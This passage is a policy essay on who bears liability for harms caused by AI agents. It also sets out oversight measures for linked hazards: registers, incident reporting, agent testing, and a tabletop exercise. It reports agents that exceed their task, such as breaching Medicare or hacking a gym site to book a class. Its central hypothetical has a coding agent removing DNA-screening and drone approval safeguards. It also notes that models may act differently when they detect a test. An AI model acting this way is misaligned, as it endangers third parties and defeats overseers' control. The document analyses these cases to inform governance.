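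The Taiwanese news article *澳洲擬祭刑責防範 AI 危害 未設防線恐涉犯罪* (葉, 2026) traces the proposed Australian offence to Britain's Bribery Act of 2010, which makes a company liable for bribes that people pay on its behalf. That Act requires a person to commit a crime first, whereas the Australian proposal would start from what the AI model did, which matters because a model has no guilty mind for a court to find. 葉 also says that companies would have to prove their precautions were sufficient, but the wording quoted in Information Age doesn't settle who has to prove what. According to the Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), new AI laws are expected from 2027. Criminal law doesn't normally apply to past conduct, so the offence would come too late to cover the Medicare breach.

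PauseAI, a campaign group, had earlier tried to use an existing law from another domain. In July 2025 it referred OpenAI to the Australian Federal Police under the country's biological weapons law, according to Information Age's *Is the new ChatGPT agent really a weapons risk?*. OpenAI had just released an agent that it rated as highly capable in biology and chemistry. The law is aimed at people who make or keep biological weapons, so it is a poor fit for a company selling a general assistant, even if the assistant might be very useful to such people.

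Responsibility becomes uncertain when different parties play different roles in a harm. TNW's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* reports on an Australian who asked his AI assistant only to book a class. The assistant broke into the gym's poorly protected website to get him a place. TNW finds little settled law on which of the parties, if any, is liable.

### Negligence, causation and defective products

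To win a negligence claim, a victim has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and caused a loss by doing so. Hammond and colleagues point out that an agent's developer and user may both escape liability if neither intended the harm or should have expected it. Courts have so far said little about what a reasonable person should expect of an agent.

To decide causation, courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. This test can work even for compound harm. In the earlier example of an outbreak that coincides with a software failure, all 200 patients left without a bed would have had one if the software had worked. The software firm therefore can't avoid liability by blaming the outbreak, although it may argue that nobody could have foreseen so much harm from a software fault.

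A party whose carelessness gives a criminal the chance to cause harm can sometimes be liable for that harm. In 1970 Britain's highest court held that the Home Office could be liable for damage to a yacht by young offenders who had escaped while their guards slept, because the guards were there to prevent that kind of escape. Synthesis screening exists to stop dangerous customers, so a supplier whose screening has lapsed is in a similar position when one gets through.

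Victims may also be unable to tell which of several careless people hurt them. In a 1948 California case, two hunters fired towards a third, who was hit in the eye by a pellet and couldn't show whose it was. The court made each hunter prove that the pellet wasn't his, and held both liable when neither could. The same reasoning might help someone who was harmed after two agents from different firms changed the same safeguard. It would help much less if there were hundreds of possible culprits, most of them innocent.

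The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes some compensation claims easier. It covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity. A manufacturer remains liable for defective updates under its control, and doesn't pay less because a third party, such as a hacker, exploited the defect.

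Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damage to property that isn't used purely for professional purposes, and loss of private data. A European health agency that suffered a breach like Medicare's couldn't claim under it. The directive also excludes free open-source software that isn't supplied commercially.

A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made ordinary negligence claims easier by letting courts presume, if a company was at fault, that the fault had caused what the AI system did. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A business that loses money through a faulty agent therefore has to rely on its contract and on national law. In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and state courts disagree on whether software is a product.

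### Commanders and states

The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, makes commanders guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This rule, called command responsibility, requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a drone can't legally commit one. A commander who sends out a drone knowing it will kill civilians is directly guilty, as with any other weapon. But a commander who was careless about how the drone would behave may not be guilty of any crime, because most war crimes require intent or knowledge.

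State responsibility avoids this difficulty, since it rarely depends on what anyone knew or intended. Under rules the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces and officials, even when they exceed their orders, and of private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It isn't responsible for everything its companies do. No public evidence suggests that the American government directed OpenAI's agent or knew what the agent was doing, so Australia would have a weak claim against the United States.

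A state can nevertheless be responsible for what it knowingly tolerates. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that had damaged two British warships in the Corfu Channel. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning, though it didn't find that Albania had laid them. A government that knew a DNA supplier's screening had failed, and let the supplier keep exporting, might face a similar argument. The law is far less settled on how much a state must do to find out about such failures.

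Victims of military mistakes often get little even when everyone knows who fired. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking jet and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States and the companies that built the ship's weapon system, but an American appeals court rejected the case in 1992 because the deaths arose from combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal responsibility.

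### The maintenance accident, traced backwards

| | Could foresee the harm | Could prevent it | Legal duty | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone operator | Hardly, since the approval step had always been there | Only by noticing that it had gone | To fly safely | Flight log |
| DNA supplier and drone contractor | In part, since they let the agent reach their safeguards | Yes, by limiting its access or testing after updates | Reasonable care; their contracts | Logs of changes to their systems |
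| Seller of the agent | Yes, once tests or complaints had revealed the habit | Yes, by barring the agent from safeguards | Contract; in some places, product liability | What the agent did at every customer |
| Model developer | The general tendency, but not these two firms | In part, through training | Unclear towards strangers | Test results and some usage data |
| State | In general terms | By making rules and enforcing them | Seldom one that victims can enforce | Declarations and approvals |

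The customer who made 40 people ill committed a crime, and the case against them is simple. The others may still have to pay, as in the yacht case.

Duties overlap most at the safeguards. Each firm should have checked its own safeguards after the update, and the seller should have built an agent that did not change them. The firm and the seller can each truthfully say that the other could have prevented the harm. This is a weak defence in court, because a harm can have more than one legal cause, but it gives each company a reason to do nothing. The weapons contractor assumes that the seller tests the agent, and the seller assumes that the contractor tests its weapons.

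If the DNA supplier discovers the fault first, it has no duty to warn a drone contractor it has never heard of. It may tell the seller, or it may only restore the hold. The seller may have a duty to warn its other customers, since product liability law in many places includes one, but normally only about dangers it knew or should have known about. A single email from the supplier could spare the two people in the car, but if the supplier says nothing, they may have no claim against anyone for the missing warning.

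The bottom half of the table changes if the model is open-weight. The developer has no control over downloaded copies, and its licence probably disclaims all liability. If a seller built the agent around a downloaded model, the seller takes the developer's place in most respects. If each firm downloaded the model and set up its own agent, there is no seller, and victims can seek redress only from the firm that harmed them. The developer still made the irreversible decision to release the model, so it is fair to ask what it knew about the model's behaviour at the time.

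If the American military is flying the drone, the injured people have fewer options. Soldiers generally can't sue their own government for injuries in service. Contractors have a defence if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of the dangers it knew about. That defence would probably fail here, because a drone without its approval step no longer matches its specifications. In combat, however, the contractor might still avoid liability, as the makers of the *Vincennes*' weapon system did. The commander, who believed that a person would approve each attack, would probably not be guilty of a crime. The United States would still be responsible to another state for an unlawful strike on that state's citizens, but the citizens would depend on their own government to take up the claim.

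### Choices that could lead to an attack

Most of this law deals with harm that has already occurred. A study from Harvard's Belfer Center, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), considers future harm instead. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and work out why. Casper and colleagues examine how specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments, at different stages of a model's life, might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack by terrorists. They outline two hypothetical scenarios and make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur.

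Distributors, such as websites that host models for download, are easy to forget. They neither build nor use the models, but they can decide which ones to accept and which to take down. In the table above, they would go between the seller and the developer.

A study like this could also matter in court. The question of what a company should have foreseen usually comes up after a disaster, when the risks look obvious. Dated predictions show what informed people thought possible beforehand, and a company that made one of the mistakes they describe would struggle to claim that nobody had thought of it. But a choice that might contribute to an attack is not necessarily a legal cause of one. The study is also about terrorists, so it is less relevant to accidents, and its three kinds of attack do not include autonomous weapons.

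### Four ways to change who pays

Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole sum from any of the responsible parties, who then settle their shares among themselves. Hammond and colleagues think this could help deal with harm from several agents, once the law has decided who is responsible for each one. Suppose a court awards the people who fell ill $10 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the DNA supplier, 40% to the seller and 10% to the developer. If the supplier and the seller are bankrupt, the developer pays all $10 million, whereas the victims would get only $1 million if each party owed just its own share.

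The objection is that a company with a tenth of the fault pays for all the harm because it has money. Large developers might respond by refusing small customers or demanding contracts that pass the risk back to those customers. But somebody has to bear the loss when the others can't pay, and the victims were not at fault.

Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness. International conventions on nuclear accidents make the plant's operator pay whether or not it was at fault, and generally protect its suppliers from claims. A similar rule for AI agents would spare victims a long argument about what a reasonable developer does. But a company can't lose more than it owns. A start-up worth $5 million loses the same amount from an accident that does $5 million in damage as from one that does $5 billion, so the rule gives it little extra reason to guard against the larger one.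 Strict liability also doesn't help a victim who can't show which agent caused the harm.

Compulsory insurance can cover damages that the responsible company can't pay. American nuclear operators have had to carry insurance since 1957. Each reactor site now needs about $500 million of cover, and a shared industry fund covers anything above that. Insurers also have an interest in inspecting what they insure, and can charge careless firms more. But to set a price, they need some idea of what could go wrong and how often. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that for the most capable AI, analysts can't list the possible catastrophes, let alone give them probabilities, and tend to infer future risks only from past ones. They propose combining invented scenarios with insurers' methods of estimating damage, but this would still miss any disaster that nobody had imagined.

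Fire insurance works because most policyholders don't have a fire in the same year, but one fault in a popular agent could produce thousands of claims in a week. Insurers tend to protect themselves with exclusions. After the NotPetya attack, Merck's insurers refused to pay claims of about $1.4 billion, arguing that the attack was an act of war. Merck won in two New Jersey courts and settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack.

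A duty to keep logs is the cheapest of the four and makes the other three work better, since every claim depends on knowing what the agent did. Without records of its agents' runs, OpenAI might never have found the Medicare breach. But nobody examined those records for weeks, so a duty to keep logs achieves little unless someone is also required to review them. Detailed logs also contain customers' secrets, and those held by a DNA supplier or a weapons firm would attract thieves. Anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can turn the log off.

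## What oversight of the interactions would need to include

Liability law decides who pays after a harm. It would not have told the drone contractor in the maintenance accident that a DNA supplier had already found the same fault in the same coding agent. Systemic governance, which is oversight that also covers the links between hazards, would have to get that warning to the contractor before the drone attacked the wrong car. It would need six functions:

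| Function | Who could perform it | Main cost | Sign that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of links between domains | A national risk office, using entries from each regulator | A small permanent staff; firms' time | It leads someone to a shared fault before the second failure |
| Body with authority to act | A council of regulators with its own staff | Agencies lose some independence | Agencies act by a deadline or explain why they won't |
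| Shared incident reports | An office that can't punish the people who report | Staff to read the reports; a risk of leaks | A practice report reaches the right people within hours |
| Tests of agents with their tools | Sellers and developers; government testers for the riskiest uses | Realistic copies of customers' systems | Test results predict failures that later occur in use |
| Safeguards that don't fail together | The firm that owns the safeguard | Duplicate equipment; slower maintenance | One keeps working when testers switch off the other |
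| Spare response capacity | Health services, emergency agencies, software firms | Staff and equipment that stand idle most of the time | Responders cope with an exercise that has two emergencies at once |

Nobody has published a budget for such a system. The first four functions mostly need people to ask questions, read and test, so they should be much cheaper than keeping hospital beds and repair teams in reserve.

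### A register and someone to act on it

Each entry in the register would name two domains and what connects them, such as a shared agent, supplier or hospital ward. It would also give the evidence for the link, the date of the last test and one person who must act if something changes. Screening entries with the four questions about bottlenecks, simpler routes and evidence would keep out links that only sound plausible.

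Finance offers a working model. Since January 2025, banks and insurers in the European Union have had to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Supervisors combined these registers and in November 2025 named 19 suppliers as critical to the financial sector, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. No single bank could have drawn up that list from its own contracts. DNA suppliers, weapons contractors and hospitals could similarly each list the agents that are able to change their safeguards. They could keep the work manageable by including only safeguards whose failure might hurt people outside the organisation. Entries should expire unless someone confirms them, because a firm can change its agent in an afternoon.

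The Federation of American Scientists calls indicators that lead to no action "dashboard theater." To avoid this, a council would need the right to question any regulator about a link and get an answer by a deadline. It would also need access to the seller's records and the power to suspend an agent's access to safeguards for a few days. That last power should be narrow, because withdrawing a popular agent from every customer overnight could start a cascade in the hospitals that rely on it.

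### Incident reports that reach other agencies

OpenAI's first warning about the Medicare breach went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and senior officials heard nine days later. Shared reporting would give companies one place to send a warning and give somebody there the job of passing it on.

The best-known model comes from aviation. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which runs the system but doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. People therefore report near misses that nobody else would have noticed. A new system that works should produce more reports at first, so a minister who treats the increase as bad news could ruin it.

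The American government has chosen a different arrangement. In October 2026 a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began 120 days of work on how to handle AI. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build its system for early warnings from AI companies about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Pressure may speed up reports of incidents that a company can't hide, but it gives employees little reason to volunteer a near miss. Anthropic, which has been fighting the Pentagon in court, may be especially wary of a system built by a Pentagon official.

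A useful report on the maintenance accident could be very short and wouldn't need to mention DNA or drones. It would identify the agent and its version, state that the agent had removed an approval step, and explain how the customer noticed.

### Testing agents together with their tools

SecureBio's test of protein-design software measured what a model could do with a specialist tool. A test for accidents would instead need to copy a customer's system, add a safeguard that blocks a routine job, and count how often the agent removes it. The jobs and safeguards should vary, because an agent that leaves a hold on DNA orders in place may still remove a confirmation screen.

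If the agent leaves the safeguard alone in all 300 runs, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its true failure rate at 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. If 3,000 customers each give the agent ten such jobs a year, a 1% rate would mean 300 disabled safeguards a year. To show with the same confidence that the expected number is below one a year, the tester would need about 90,000 runs without a failure.

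A computer can run that many tests, but the copies will never match every customer's system. The Federation also warns that models may behave differently when they detect a test. Testing before release can therefore catch common behavior but not rare behavior, and the seller still has to monitor the agent at customers' sites. A regulator can judge the tests by checking whether agents that did badly in them also cause more incidents in use.

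### Safeguards and spare capacity

A second safeguard helps much less if it shares a weakness with the first. With the numbers from the earlier example, in which a tenth of failures have a common cause, a second check would cut missed orders about ninefold instead of a hundredfold.

A second check bought from a different company may still miss the same problems as the first. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of the same program separately, and ran each on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance, because people find the same parts of a problem difficult. AI models trained on much of the same text may also fail on the same cases.

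A different kind of check is safer, such as a physical switch or a hold that the maintenance agent has no permission to change. The hold follows the principle of least privilege, which is to give an agent only the access its job requires. But when the hold blocks an update, an employee has to come and release it, and the firm bought the agent partly to avoid such interruptions.

Organisations can reduce the cost of spare capacity by sharing it. The hospital system in the earlier example was 200 beds short when an outbreak and a software failure coincided. Four such systems could share a reserve of 200 beds and pay for 50 each, which is enough if only one of them runs short at a time. But if all four use the same software and it fails during an outbreak that affects them all, they will be 800 beds short, and the reserve will cover a quarter of the need. A shared reserve should therefore include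 at least one partner with different software.

### The Federation's foundation and five pillars

*Converging Risks* proposes many of these functions as part of a wider programme. It relies on the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which every layer of defence has holes and a serious failure occurs when the holes line up. A single cause is dangerous if it can open holes in several layers at once.

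The foundation is the government's own competence. The Federation wants more money and staff for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the US Department of Commerce that evaluates AI models. It also wants permanent technical staff in other agencies, trusted channels to AI developers and other governments, and a reserve corps of outside experts who already have security clearance and could join within days of a crisis. The five pillars are:

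1. Measurement: test whether AI systems work reliably in realistic conditions, and watch for early signs of dangerous abilities.
2. Control of the technology: protect models from theft, limit dangerous capabilities and require developers to publish safety plans.
3. Control of how organisations use AI: demand more testing and human control where mistakes could be grave, and create a national hub for incident reports.
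4. Advantage for defenders: give trusted defenders early access to powerful tools and delay wider release.
5. Resilience: prepare hospitals, utilities and governments for the failures that prevention misses.

The third pillar does the most to address interactions. The Federation says organisations shouldn't put AI into complex, tightly coupled processes without a strong reason, a recommendation that directly applies normal accident theory. It also recommends war games, because tests of a single model can't show how several organisations will react to one another under pressure.

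The main omission is that the Federation of American Scientists does not say who should run the new capacity. It asks whether the capacity should sit in the Commerce Department, the National Security Council, Homeland Security, Defense, Energy, the intelligence agencies or some mixture of these, but does not choose. It also does not say how much authority and money the capacity needs. The Federation found it easier to bring experts together by field, even for a project about convergence, and most of the earlier workshop memos listed on its *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project* page cover one domain each, such as biology or nuclear risk.

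### Other proposals and commitments

The proposal that deals most directly with an interaction covers only the one between cybersecurity and physical safety. The World Economic Forum's *Why cybersecurity and physical autonomous AI must be governed together* (2026) argues that once an AI system can act in the physical world, as humanoid robots, self-driving vehicles and drones do, a cyberattack on it can injure people. Because specialists in computer security and in physical safety each understand half of this problem, the article recommends involving both in design, standards and purchasing. This would help at the drone contractor, where a software change became a physical danger. But the article is mainly advice to leaders, would give regulators no new powers, and does not cover the link to biology.

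The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an AI safety research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, partly addresses interactions. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) organise most of its priorities by hazard, including screening DNA orders under biology and repairing software flaws faster under cybersecurity. A companion report has ten principles for managing agents, including least privilege, auditable records, and stability among agents working together. It describes responsibility as shared among developers, organisations that use agents, cloud companies and open-source projects.

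The Consensus describes itself as "not a policy document" and says that practices for groups of agents and for agents' supply chains are still being researched. A common cause is most likely to arise in those areas. The Consensus also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so companies need stronger incentives as well as better science.

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, thinks governments are starting to agree on the gravest dangers of AI. Its July 2026 report, *The Essential Convergence*, names four, according to the Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report*: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that people can't control. For all of them, it recommends safety tests before release, reports of serious incidents within about 72 hours, and extra precautions for models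 trained with around 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations. The incident reports could reveal links between the dangers, but only if someone compares the reports.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, also lists hazards side by side. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

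The companies have since set a deadline of 31 December for hiring the auditors, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Four layers of checking should catch more faults inside a developer than one would. But all four apply to the same company, and both safeguards in the maintenance accident belonged to customers of a separate firm.

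The White House task force could fill that gap, but its first assignment divides the risks by area, as is usual. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to evaluate risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and control of models. The advisers could add a chapter on the links between these areas with little extra work.

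Britain wants an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers report risks and incidents quickly, independent experts check how developers manage risk, and AI stays out of the hands of bad actors. These aims would apply in any domain, but none concerns interactions. A new cabinet committee on AI, which the prime minister will chair, may matter more because ministers from several departments could act together on a shared fault. Britain has also budgeted £500 million for AI testing, cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the plan needs the United States and China on board.

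### Lessons from financial-stability councils

Before 2008, financial regulators mostly watched one kind of firm each. A London unit of the insurer AIG had sold huge amounts of protection against losses on mortgage investments. US state regulators supervised AIG's insurance companies, and a small federal agency that specialised in savings banks supervised the group. None of them acted on the risk that AIG's failure posed to the banks that had bought the protection. In September 2008 the US government had to rescue the company.

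Governments then created councils to watch the whole financial system. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council, created in 2010, brings together the heads of the main regulators under the treasury secretary. It can place a large nonbank financial firm under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The European Systemic Risk Board issues warnings and recommendations, and the authorities that receive a recommendation must act or explain why not. Britain's Financial Policy Committee, part of the Bank of England, can give binding directions to two regulators.

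The American council's clearest success came from pressing a member to act, but that pressure did not ensure that the member chose the right remedy. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission lacked the votes to reform money market funds, which had suffered a run in 2008. The council published its own proposals, and the commission adopted reforms in 2014. But the funds suffered another run in March 2020, and the central bank had to support them again. One of the 2014 rules let funds restrict withdrawals in a crisis, which appears to have encouraged investors to leave before the restrictions began.

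The council used its strongest power to place four companies under central-bank supervision, but none of them was still under it by October 2018. The insurer MetLife sued and won in 2016, partly because the council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into financial trouble or what supervision would cost it. The council released the other three, one of them after it had sold most of its lending business. An AI council would face the same demand for estimates and would have much less data to base them on.

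Britain's committee shows what can go wrong when a risk extends beyond an overseer's mandate. In September 2022 a sudden rise in interest rates forced pension funds to sell government bonds, which pushed rates higher and forced more sales. The committee had studied this danger in 2018, but it had assumed a smaller rise in rates, and it had no power to direct the pensions regulator. The Bank of England had to buy £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the spiral.

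The Bank then ran an exercise with about 50 banks, insurers and funds, completed in 2024. Each firm said what it would do in the same imaginary crisis, and the Bank compared the answers. Some funds were counting on loans that the banks did not intend to make, which no test of a single firm could have found. Hospitals, software firms and emergency agencies could compare their plans in the same way, and might find that several are counting on the same repair team.

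The comparison with finance has limits. Financial regulators can measure most exposures in money and have the legal right to see firms' accounts. A lapse in DNA screening and a fault in a drone have no common unit of measurement, and some of the relevant firms work in secret. A central bank can create money in an emergency, but a government cannot quickly train more nurses. Finance therefore gives good evidence that a council needs data, staff and the right to an answer, but weaker evidence that a council would prevent AI disasters.

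### A new agency or a coordinating body

A new agency would have its own budget and one person in charge, but it would take years to build and would have to hire experts away from other agencies. A coordinating body can start sooner and leave the experts where they are, but its members may protect their own agencies' authority. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the White House task force puts scattered work "under one roof" but also contains rival camps, one more open to oversight and one wary of slowing the industry. Scott Kupor, one of its leaders, suggested that the task force may end up dividing AI regulation among agencies.

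A coordinating body is the better first step if it has permanent staff and the few powers described above. A committee that only meets and shares papers would probably have the same weaknesses as the financial councils, without having their data.

### Controlling models or physical bottlenecks

Controls on models have wide reach, since training a model not to remove safeguards benefits every customer, including those no regulator has thought about. But these controls stop working once people can download an equally capable model without them, and open-weight models are only months behind the leading models in cyber abilities.

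Checks at physical bottlenecks, such as DNA synthesis, work whichever model a customer has used, and they involve far fewer companies than there are people who can run a model. But coding agents have almost no physical bottleneck. An intruder needs only a computer and a connection, and the computing power for an attack may come from a rented machine on another continent.

The best place to apply oversight therefore depends on the hazard. In biology, governments should give priority to the physical bottleneck, DNA synthesis. For coding agents, they have to rely more on controlling the model, the seller and the permissions that customers grant. For weapons, armies can test the whole system before they accept it. But a physical bottleneck may depend on software, as the DNA supplier's did, so any government that relies on synthesis screening also has to control what can change the screening program.

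### Prevention or resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for resilience. Experts disagree about where AI is heading, they argue, and a policy that suits one forecast may do harm if another proves right. They therefore prefer measures that help in either case, such as better cyber defence, incident reporting and support for the institutions that respond to crises.

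They also argue that a model usually can't identify harmful requests, because harm depends on context. A persuasive email may be marketing or fraud, and the model that writes it has no information about the recipient. Defences such as email filters can use context that the model lacks. Finally, they warn that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Having many models and defenders might be safer because one error would affect fewer people.

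This last argument bears on compound risk because the maintenance accident depends on thousands of firms sharing one agent. Resilience also helps with links that nobody has listed. A hospital that can work on paper for a week is better prepared for a software fault, a cyberattack or a power cut.

Some harm has to be prevented because no response can reverse it. A bank can restore its records from a backup, but people killed in an epidemic can't be brought back. Compound events are also the most likely to exhaust the capacity on which resilience depends. A government may find it easier to promise a good response than to confront a powerful company. The Federation of American Scientists, which wants both prevention and resilience, says that resilience should not become an excuse for tolerating preventable hazards.

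The amount of prevention a hazard needs depends mostly on whether people can recover from it. When failures are small and reversible, as most software faults are, it makes sense to let people use the technology and to invest in repair. Prevention deserves more money in fields like biology, where a single failure could spread irreversibly, even if most precautions turn out to be unnecessary.

### Three objections to a broad mandate

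Joint oversight could blur duties, for example if several offices shared synthesis screening. The council can avoid this by overseeing only the connections between domains. The biosecurity office would still be responsible for the supplier's screening, and the council for finding out who else uses the same coding agent. There will still be some disputes over which body is responsible. One way to check whether the division is clear is to ask the council and the biosecurity office separately who acts first in a given case, and compare their answers.

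A second objection is that a government could use the body's power to suspend software across the economy against a company it disliked. The fear is realistic, given the court ruling that the US government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. The power should therefore cover only an agent's access to safeguards and end after a few days unless a court extends it. The council should publish its reasons afterwards. These limits can't prevent every abuse, because a three-day suspension could still badly hurt a small firm, so the law should provide compensation for orders that turn out to be unjustified.

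The third concerns secrets, since every extra reader of a report could leak it. Short reports like the one described above reduce the danger, and only cleared specialists would see the details of the order or the weapon. Even a short report could lead an attacker to look for other customers of the agent. The seller should therefore get the warning first and have a few hours to fix the fault before others hear of it.

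### A checklist for assessors

An assessor can ask a firm or a regulator these questions. An answer should count only if a document or a test result supports it.

- Which safeguards can the agent change, and who gave it permission?
- After each update, does anyone try the safeguard itself, for example with a dummy order?
- Who knows which other organisations use the same agent?
- Would the backup still work if the agent, its model or the office network failed?
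- Who outside the organisation hears about a lapse, and within how many hours?
- Can that person order anyone to do anything?
- Which two emergencies at once would be too much for the responders, and have they practised for both?
- When do the emergency powers expire, and who reviews how officials used them?

### A tabletop exercise

This tabletop exercise runs the maintenance accident through the proposed system and takes about half a day. The players represent the DNA supplier, the drone contractor, the agent vendor, the model developer, the joint council, the two domains' regulators and a hospital network. Each player gets only the information their organisation would have.

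| Time in the story | What the players learn | What they have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The supplier's dummy order goes through without review | Whether to report the fault or only restore the hold |
| Hour 2 | The council receives a report that names the agent and says it removed an approval step | Whether one report is enough to contact the seller |
| Hour 4 | The seller's records show similar changes at 14 of several thousand customers | Whom to warn first, and how much to tell them |
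| Hour 5 | One of the 14 has an entry in the register that only cleared staff can open | Who may call the contractor |
| Hour 7 | The contractor tests a full attack sequence and finds that the approval step is missing | Whether to ground every drone with the same software |
| Hour 9 | The hospital network says it can't keep patient records running without the agent | Whether to withdraw the agent or only its access to safeguards |
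| Hour 24 | A news site reports that a rogue AI has armed drones and released a virus | Who answers, and what they can say truthfully |

The organiser should record how long the warning takes to reach the contractor, how many people see sensitive details, and how many customers lose a service they needed. A group could warn the contractor within six hours and still do badly if it shut down the hospitals' records before then.

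The group should then replay the story with one function missing. Without the register, the seller knows that a customer has lost an approval step but may not realise that the step controlled a weapon. Without the dummy order, nothing happens at hour 0, and the council may first hear of the fault from a hospital. Comparing the rounds gives a rough idea of which functions are worth their cost, although players who know the story will be quicker the second time.

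In the last round, both firms run the agent on a model they downloaded and set up themselves, so there is no seller to call and no common set of records. The supplier can still report the fault, but the council doesn't know who else has the same model unless the register lists it. If the register is incomplete, the council has to choose between issuing a public warning, which attackers will also read, and calling every firm whose safeguards it considers critical.
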